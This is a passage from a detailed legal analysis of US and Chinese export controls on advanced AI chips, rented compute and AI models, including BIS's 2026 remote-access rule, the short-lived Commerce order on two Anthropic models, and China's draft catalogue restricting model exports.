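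Its central provision, section 744.24, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a Chinese customer crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 chips, citing TechCrunch. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer and faster. For Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, the number is about 330.

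Only the capacity available to companies from those places counts, so a data centre with 50,000 chips and no such customers needs no licence under section 744.24. Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. BIS refers to "an entity" in one passage of its explanation and to "companies" in another, so there is some doubt about whether ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each count together. WilmerHale's summary suggests that they do.

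The examples below show how section 744.24 fits with BIS's reading of the older section 744.23. In each, a Chinese company rents H100s in Japan, a country to which advanced chips can normally go without a licence.

| The data centre | H100s the Chinese company rents | Aggregate TPP | Over the limit in 744.24? | Over half the capacity, so within 744.23 as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
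| 10,000 H100s | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| Two linked sites with 2,000 H100s each | 400 at each site | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
| 300 H100s | 200 | 3.2 million | No | Yes |

TPP measures the chips' speed, not the total computing they do. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, yet it gets 50% more computing than one that rents 1,400 for four months.

WilmerHale call the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let suppliers ship more than twice as much without a licence. That allowance was 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), or about 1,700 H100s. But the Diffusion Rule would have counted all the chips a recipient took in, whoever its customers were, while section 744.24 counts only what a data centre supplies to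 companies from the countries concerned. The new rule is therefore far more generous to a data centre in Switzerland with Swiss customers.

#### Indirect customers

The words "to or for" also cover some arrangements made through an intermediary. If a data centre rents chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one, the capacity counts. According to Holland & Knight, it also counts if the Singaporean company provides models to a Chinese one. Taken literally, this could include a start-up that trains its own model on rented chips and sells it to customers in several countries, including China. The chip supplier would then need to know both who the data centre's customers are and what those customers sell.

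BIS requires the supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A supplier also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule when it knows that controlled American items inside a foreign-made machine will be put to such a use, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains.

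BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. An online shop in China can therefore rent any number of chips to choose which products to show its customers, provided that the arrangement is reported to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software.

#### Chips that are already abroad

Suppose the Malaysian data centre received its chips lawfully, at first serves only Malaysian customers, and then rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved, because the EAR define that term to include a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. The operator needs a licence for the change even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS requires anyone who supplies such chips without a licence to notify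 the recipient of this requirement.

Data centres that were already supplying "significant" computing power to these companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. After that, they face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS has also not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

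#### The added countries

Under a separate provision, sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, now requires a licence, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can therefore receive the Californian chip without a licence, but a locally owned competitor cannot. The exemption does not cover the requirements of section 744.24, so both companies need a licence to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold.

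Holland & Knight's summary of the rule lists six destinations, including the United Arab Emirates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names only the other five as diversion risks. BIS eased its controls on the Emirates in July 2026. Most shipments of advanced chips there still need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but shipments that involve only approved companies need none.

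The rule also affects the factory in Taiwan. Chip factories and packaging firms now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Designers in some friendly countries cannot qualify as authorized, and the law firm Holland & Knight specifically mentions Israel.

### Did BIS have the power to do this?

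BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the government to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. WilmerHale doubts that this covers everything in the new rule, because BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The firm also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new power to control remote access. The House has passed the bill, but it will lapse unless the Senate does too before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The government seems to have been divided, since BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

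BIS answers that section 744.24 is "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to obtain the chips, and in BIS's view the new rule stops it from renting the same computing power instead. BIS can add that the licence requirement formally applies to the chips, not the rental. The United States has long controlled goods according to their use. American exporters need a licence even for ordinary, unlisted equipment if they know it is for a missile or chemical weapons programme.

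This argument is strong when the chips have not yet left the supplier. An exporter who knows that the chips are going to a data centre for a Chinese customer is exporting an item for a prohibited use, and the Act allows BIS to control such exports. The argument is weaker when the chips are already in Malaysia and the operator then takes on a Chinese customer. BIS can compare this to a machine tool bought to make car parts that later makes missile parts in the same workshop. The operator can reply that it rented out computing power before and still does, and that BIS said for years that the customer of such a service receives no item. The 90-day requirement is hardest to defend for operators that already had Chinese customers. Their use of the chips has not changed, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition these operators would break by carrying on.

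The unpassed bill does not settle whether BIS already has this power. To end an argument, legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has, and American courts are wary of reading much into failed bills. BIS's own advisory opinions weaken its position more than the bill does. Since 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. But a company may struggle to get its case heard, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. A court might consider the question only when BIS tries to punish someone.

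BIS has a legally safer way to control remote users when the chips need a licence anyway. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows BIS to consider applications to send certain advanced chips to China case by case. One condition is that the recipient must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Because the recipient accepts this condition to get the chips, BIS does not have to show that renting them out is an export. BIS can now use the same method in Malaysia and the other added countries, and these licences would still be required even if a court struck down section 744.24.

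### What BIS can do to a foreign operator

If the Malaysian operator ignores the rule, BIS cannot send officers to switch off its machines, but it can put the operator on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom nobody may supply specified items subject to the EAR without a licence. Because of the foreign direct product rule, listing can also cut off the operator's supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. An operator that plans to expand, or that needs spare parts and software updates, therefore has a strong reason to comply, but the reason is weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants and expects to run them until they wear out.

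BIS also puts pressure on governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the American export control system. Malaysia has no obligation under the EAR to police its data centres for the United States, but its companies could lose access to chips if it does not.

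## Can the United States control a model, or access to it, as an export?

Chip controls affect who can train and run a model, but not who may receive a finished one. The US government has tried twice to control finished models directly. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of some advanced models on its control list, but it never enforced the entry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to block foreigners from accessing two of its models, and withdrew the order after 18 days.

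### The control on weights

Each type of item on the EAR's control list has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code for model weights was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to D for software. BIS created the entry in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Performing that many operations would take 25,000 H100 chips nearly four months at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. The control did not cover published weights, however large the model.

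An exception covered recipients headquartered in allied countries, as *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains. A French company could therefore usually have received such weights without a licence, while a Malaysian one could not.

BIS also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new foreign direct product rule for 4E091, which covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A Malaysian company that trained a very large model in Kuala Lumpur on Taiwanese-made chips could have needed an American licence to send its own weights to a partner in Indonesia. International lawyers already object when the United States controls a foreign chip because the factory used American equipment. Weights have an even weaker connection to the United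 States, because the equipment only helped to make the chips that trained them.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a "red flag", a sign of possible evasion that an exporter should look into, for cloud providers in the United States that supply computing power to train a 4E091 model for certain foreign-owned customers. Faegre Drinker gives the example of a provider that trains a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign firm and then hands over the weights. The subsidiary could presumably pass them on to its parent.

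In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal the rule, as many commentators imply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Commerce told the GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO also found the instruction not to enforce the rule to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted it. BIS did not remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, when, as Holland & Knight note, it also removed the accompanying foreign direct product rule.

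### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting transfers of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a recently released version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" "wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

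Under the EAR, a foreign person is, with few exceptions, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, and any company incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers.

The dispute began after another American company, reportedly Amazon, found a jailbreak (a way to make a model ignore its safeguards) for Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were present in other public models. Outsiders could not easily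 check which account was right.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said its other models would stay available to customers. The order took effect worldwide in an evening because one American company controlled all access to the models. Enforcing an order about chips already abroad, by contrast, depends on paperwork, inspections and the host state's help.

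On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Those partners no longer needed a licence for their foreign employees, and neither did Anthropic for its own. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models by 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

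International law presents little difficulty, since the United States was regulating what an American company did from American territory, but there are doubts under American law. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to tell a person that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision applies unless there is an item to control and someone exports or transfers it.

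Lutnick did not cite 4E091, although it was still in the regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) dismisses 4E091 as a basis for control on the understanding that BIS repealed it in May 2025. A better explanation for Lutnick's omission is that 4E091 covered only weights, which Anthropic's customers never received. BIS had also told every company to ignore the control, so enforcing it against one would have been awkward.

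### Is a model "technology"?

The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". Weights fit this definition fairly well, since they are information and nobody can run the model without them. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. BIS evidently considered them technology too, since it gave them an E code.

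But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown say that Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology, and that the letter does not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos is necessary. Commerce could correctly reply that the weights are necessary to use the program that runs them, but that program may be ordinary software that nobody needs a licence to export. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it can hardly refer to neural networks.

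Commerce could instead classify a model as software. That would weaken its case for restricting access by foreigners in the United States, because the rule about them covers technology and source code (the instructions a programmer writes) but not object code (the version a computer executes).

### Does a user who only gets answers receive an export?

When a customer in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's servers process it and send back an answer, but the model's weights don't move. Mayer Brown read BIS's old advice on cloud computing as covering remote use of software too, and the three opinions that contain that advice were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has yet to pass, raises the same doubt about BIS's power over remote access to models as it does about its power over rented chips.

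Lutnick's theory was that access amounts to a "release" of the model. Harvard Law Review tests this theory against a 2016 BIS rule. BIS explained at the time that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Someone who chats with Fable doesn't see its weights, architecture or code. By this standard, an ordinary conversation reveals nothing about how to build the model.

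Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, the government can argue that access gives away the technology piece by piece.

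Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's outputs to object code. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, though slowly and imperfectly, and the EAR still do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If that possibility is not enough for a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the regulations expressly exclude object code, and BIS has made no such choice about a model's outputs. Even so, distillation requires a great many questions, so it might justify a licence requirement for customers who send millions of them, but not for people who send only a few.

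The EAR also exclude technology and software that the owner has already published. According to Harvard Law Review, this gives Anthropic a plausible defence. The defence is weak for the weights, which Anthropic kept secret. But if selling access releases a model, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to a very large public before the letter came. Commerce would then have to argue that access reveals enough of the model to be an export but not enough to be publication. It could point out that customers have no copy to pass on, though this also suggests that they have received no export.

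BIS's November rule on rented chips does not help it control access to a model that stays on servers in the United States, because the rule relies on the concept of an in-country transfer, which has to take place within a foreign country. BIS could try to argue that serving a model to new customers is such a transfer only if the developer had first copied the weights to a data centre abroad, for example in Japan, and then began to serve those customers from there.

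### Foreigners inside the United States

A company can export technology without sending it abroad. Under section 734.13(b) of the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California therefore counts as an export to India.

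The rule applies to a developer's staff much as it does to a chip company's. An engineer who handles the weights has access to the technology itself. If exporting those weights to India requires a licence, an Indian engineer needs one to work on them. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it could make it much harder for American developers to recruit abroad. The second letter dealt with the immediate problem for Mythos 5 by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees.

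The Canadian student in Boston gets the same answers as the customer in Toronto and never sees the weights. A deemed export also requires a release, so if her conversation reveals no technology, her nationality makes no difference. Commerce has an even weaker case against her than against the customer in Toronto, because even the answers she receives stay in the United States.

### Can one letter cover the whole world?

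Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS can use one to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a draft or asking for comments. It has used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The method is well established, and the Export Control Reform Act expressly mentions interim controls imposed by informing a person that a licence is required.

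The scope of Lutnick's letter is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in every country, whatever they wanted the model for. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives some factual basis for worry about foreign intelligence services, but they find no precedent for turning that worry into a worldwide requirement.

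The government could defend the breadth of the order as a precaution. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada, and a developer that cannot identify its users cannot promise to keep him out. Rozenshtein thinks a complete ban on foreign access would need this kind of justification, and that the justification would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which was in dispute. The argument is reasonable for a few days while engineers look at a newly discovered jailbreak, but it weakens as the ban continues because the company can start to verify its customers. The exemptions of 26 June suggest that Commerce could distinguish between users once it had time.

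Section 4817 lists no countries, so it suits a worldwide control better. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with an opportunity for public comment. Commerce would have to show that Fable and Mythos, or the kind of technology they belong to, had gone through that process.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can respond that Commerce could send another such letter at any time.

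On balance, Commerce had a plausible case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling all foreign use. Rozenshtein views the legal framework more favorably, calling it "facially plausible", but he wrote three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter. He too found it far from clear that remote use is an export.

### Controlling what the model produces

Controlling a model's answers avoids much of this difficulty. If a model gives a user abroad the working details of a controlled device, the user has received those details, whether or not the model or access to it counts as an export. Rozenshtein points out that the EAR's definition of technology could cover some answers, such as information needed to develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. The provider would then be exporting the answer, much as if an employee had emailed the same text.

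The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, could apply in a similar way. They control weapons and "technical data", which includes the information needed to design or build weapons. Suppose an engineer in France asks an American company's model how to make a part for a missile's guidance system. If the answer contains technical data, the company may need the State Department's permission to send it.

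Much would depend on where the information came from. Both sets of regulations exclude most information that is already public, so a model that repeats a textbook releases nothing controlled. But a model may also combine published facts into a design that nobody has published. The provider is unlikely to know which has happened, since nobody checks the answers for export compliance before they go out. It could still face civil penalties, which American export law can impose on exporters who did not know they were breaking the rules.

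Lutnick's letter did not take this approach. According to Harvard Law Review, it did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled items they might help to develop. The government could not use a control on answers to justify banning every conversation, since most answers contain nothing controlled and the dangerous ones do not yet exist when the user logs in. The natural way to comply with such a control is to filter questions and answers. The control works only while the model runs on someone else's servers. Once a user in France has downloaded a model, it produces its answers in France, and nothing leaves the United States.

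### What power remains

Since 19 November 2026, the control list has had no entry specific to model weights. The table shows the resulting legal position in early December for a closed model on servers in the United States.

| What happens | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to Malaysia | The weights | Almost certainly | Usually not |
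| A Malaysian employee in California works on the weights | Access to the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Usually not |
| A customer in Malaysia asks questions | Answers | Doubtful | Usually not |
| A Malaysian student in Boston asks questions | Answers | Very doubtful | Usually not |
| A customer in Malaysia gets an answer with controlled technical details | Those details | Probably | Often, depending on the details |

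"Usually not" has exceptions because catch-all controls require a licence even for unlisted items if the use or the user is dangerous enough. Section 744.22 is one such control and covers any item subject to the EAR, so a developer would need a licence to send its weights to a Chinese military-intelligence service whether or not 4E091 applied.

BIS has a firmer legal basis when it regulates US persons instead of items. Section 744.6 of the EAR forbids US persons to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence services without a licence, and providing a service can count as support. If Anthropic knew that a customer worked for one of these intelligence services, BIS would not need to prove that the model's answers are exports. But this power depends on who the customer is, so it cannot justify cutting off everyone abroad.

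BIS could also write a new rule. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has agreed a permanent entry. BIS could then publish technical criteria for dangerous models, so that every developer would know in advance whether its model needed a licence. Unlike the June letter, the rule would be public and would not single out one company, but it would not make access to a model an export. Access would count as an export only if a court accepted BIS's reading of "release" or Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

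The president also has emergency powers over foreign transactions, under the statute behind most American sanctions. The Treasury has used them to stop Americans from providing some cloud-based services to Russia. Harvard Law Review nevertheless regards them as an even weaker basis for the June order, because the statute protects "informational materials", and Legion argues that Fable and its answers are such materials. A licensing system for weights might also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build the constitutional protections into any such system anyway.

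Meanwhile the government has relied on cooperation. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of advanced models before release. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In August officials showed companies a framework for such reviews. It exempted open-weight models, but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. These arrangements do not depend on what counts as an export. A developer may refuse to cooperate, but it knows that Commerce once responded to a disagreement over a jailbreak with a letter that took two models off the market in an evening.

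## When does Chinese law treat a model as exported?

On 16 October 2026, a month before BIS removed model weights from its control list, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding them to a Chinese list. Their proposal, Announcement No. 48, was a draft list of technologies that companies could not export, or could export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce also addressed the question behind Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, taking the view that a foreigner who merely uses a Chinese model over a network does not receive an export.

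### Two systems of control

China controls technology exports under two separate systems. The older one rests on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology import and export, under which MOFCOM and MOST keep a catalogue. The current version, the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has a short list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of those that need a licence. Companies may export other technology without a licence but must file the contract. In a 2020 dispute over TikTok, the government added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the app unless it sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

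The newer system covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. It is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and regulations that took effect in December 2024. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026) points out that the catalogue is not part of this system, and Announcement No. 48 concerns only the catalogue.

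Under the catalogue, technology is exported only when it moves from inside China to outside it. Under the Export Control Law, a Chinese citizen or company also exports a controlled item by providing it to a foreigner, much as in an American deemed export. The Export Control Law also has a catch-all control, so a developer could need a licence for an unlisted model if it knew that the recipient wanted the model for weapons of mass destruction.

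### What the ministries proposed

The draft has 40 entries, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries would prohibit exports and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibited group includes tools that write malicious code and alter it to escape detection, high-performance AI agents for defence or core government systems, and large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". Companies would need a licence to export certain chip designs, software that finds security flaws, methods of running more than 10,000 AI chips as one cluster, and agents above set levels of ability. One threshold is the ability to break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with minimum rates of accuracy and success, according to 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026).

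For large models, the licence requirement covers "core technology", which means the weights but also important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. It applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
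- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

The Straits Times implies that a model must also have been trained on sensitive data. Lawyers at Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training data as a separate ground for control, which fits the draft's structure better.

The first test is the one BIS used for 4E091, and no Chinese model would meet it yet. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold (cited in ChinaTalk, 2026). Four Chinese models meet the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

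A model can pass one test and fall far short of the other because many Chinese developers, who are short of chips, use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model activates only a small part of its network for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. One of the four models has 2.4 trillion parameters and, judging by its name, uses 95 billion of them for each token. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. This model would therefore need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, whereas a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for each token would need about seven trillion. This makes the parameter count the better measure of large Chinese models, though a developer can stay under the parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion.

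The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, and the ranking may concern overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use. ChinaTalk observes that the draft names no ranking body and that the existing ones often disagree. A cheap, popular model of middling ability might qualify on use alone. Because the ranking counts at the time of export, a developer who needs a licence for a model could stop needing one a few months later if enough competitors overtake it.

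### Which parts are in force?

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted the revised catalogue by early December. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times after comments closed, still describes the entries as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) does too; it is dated 3 December but may have been written earlier.

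Until the revised catalogue takes effect, however, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register with the Ministry of Commerce. This requirement began on 16 October and also covers exports that had begun but were not completed by then. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control together with its technology. The ministry can specify further cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

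Registration gives the ministry information but is not a licence. Until the ministries adopt the draft, a company could therefore register and then export even a technology they propose to prohibit, unless the 2025 catalogue or another law already stops it. ChinaTalk finds no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a duty to register, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. It adds that developers have a reason to publish large models quickly, since the final rules would not cover technology that is already public.

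DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered within a week and then went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account of the state broadcaster cited in 世界新聞網's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. The two cases may not be typical, because the government wanted to calm foreign fears of a ban at the time, but they suggest that it intends to let open releases continue.

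### One model, four routes

Under the draft, a company in Hangzhou that has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in China and has not published it would need a licence to export the weights. The Ministry of Commerce said in a set of questions and answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that whether a company is exporting depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside.

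| Route | What reaches people abroad | Result under the draft | Must the company register now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service from Hangzhou | Answers | No export | Apparently not |
| Licence of the weights to a Malaysian firm | The weights | Export, with an ordinary licence | Yes |
| Deployment in the company's own data centre in Malaysia | The weights, still under the company's control | Export, with an automatic licence available | Unclear |
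| Open-weight release | A copy for anyone who wants one | Export, with an automatic licence available | Apparently yes |

The ministry says the controls do not cover use through an app, a website or a connection to the customer's own software, even when the model itself is restricted. This is the opposite of the theory in Lutnick's letter, and it benefits Chinese developers who earn money from foreign users. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device. This exclusion fits its test less well, because someone who runs a model on a phone has a copy of some weights. The ministry presumably means small, compressed versions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the ministry has not defined "lightweight", so a company cannot avoid the licence requirement by applying the term to a full model.

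If the company licenses the weights to a Malaysian firm, it exports them even though it keeps the intellectual property. The ministry has offered easier procedures for the other three routes, but not for this one. Ordinary technology export licences are slow to obtain. The exporter needs approval before it begins substantive negotiations, and can apply for the licence only after it has a signed contract.

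Copying the weights to a data centre in Malaysia is also an export, even if the company never gives anyone else access to them. The ministry would grant automatic licences for deployment on a company's "own cloud" abroad and in other cases where the risk is relatively controllable, but it did not explain whether rented servers qualify. That matters to developers such as Z.AI, which offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times. Using Amazon's cloud would not be a problem for a restricted model that the developer has already published, but for an unpublished one the developer might have to apply for an ordinary licence because the machines belong to Amazon.

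Releasing a model's weights openly gives away more than any other route, yet it would be easier for the company than a private sale to one Malaysian customer. The ministry says companies with an automatic licence can essentially export as soon as they file. Once the model is public, the controls no longer apply to what the company has published. ChinaTalk stresses that the published material may be only part of the technology, since most developers who publish their weights keep their training code and data private. Selling the training code separately could still require a licence.

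Automatic licensing of open models is hard to defend as a security measure, because nobody can recall a published model. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since open models have won Chinese developers users and trust abroad, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source development. The developer must still tell the ministry before publishing, which gives officials a chance to object informally. The ministries could also withdraw the easier procedure later without changing the definition of an export.

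### When the training data decide

A smaller model can fall under the draft because of the data it was trained on. The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". Core data are the most sensitive category in Chinese law and include data that bear directly on national security. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

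A company that trains a model on important data in Hangzhou and sends only the weights to Malaysia still needs a licence for the weights, even though the data stay in China. If it also sends the data, it must follow China's separate procedures for exporting data. The government has reason to want both controls, because a model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data, and may learn something valuable even from data that it never repeats.

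The draft has two exceptions for important data, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal sets out. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, but the developer must also meet three further conditions:

- The data have not substantially improved the model's ability to do research and development on core technology in the field concerned.
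- The developer has taken the necessary security measures.
- The model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 20 billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 long books. The share alone is a loose limit for a large model, so much depends on the other conditions. The last condition will be difficult to prove, because no developer can try every question that might draw out a memorised passage. The exceptions do not help with the other tests, so a model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs a licence even if its data is harmless.

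It is unclear whether a company may offer foreigners even online access to a model trained on core data. The ministry's statement that online service is not an export refers to "restricted" models, and models trained on core data would be prohibited. Under the ministry's general test, online access should not count as an export, because only the model's answers move abroad. But the draft entry mentions models that "provide services" after training on core data, so a cautious company would probably not rely on the general test alone.

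### Training abroad and moving the company

Suppose the Hangzhou company instead trains its model on rented chips in Malaysia. The weights are created there, so licensing them to an Indonesian firm would not move restricted technology out of China. Under the ministry's test, the transaction seems to fall outside the catalogue, although the ministry's answers do not cover models trained entirely abroad.

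However, the company has probably already exported something. To train the model in Malaysia, its engineers would normally send source code, the network design or an early checkpoint from Hangzhou, and the draft lists all of these as core technology. The ministry offers automatic licences for data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad and for joint research with foreign resources, but a company that only rents foreign-owned chips may qualify for neither. If the company later downloads the finished weights to Hangzhou, sending them abroad again would be an ordinary export.

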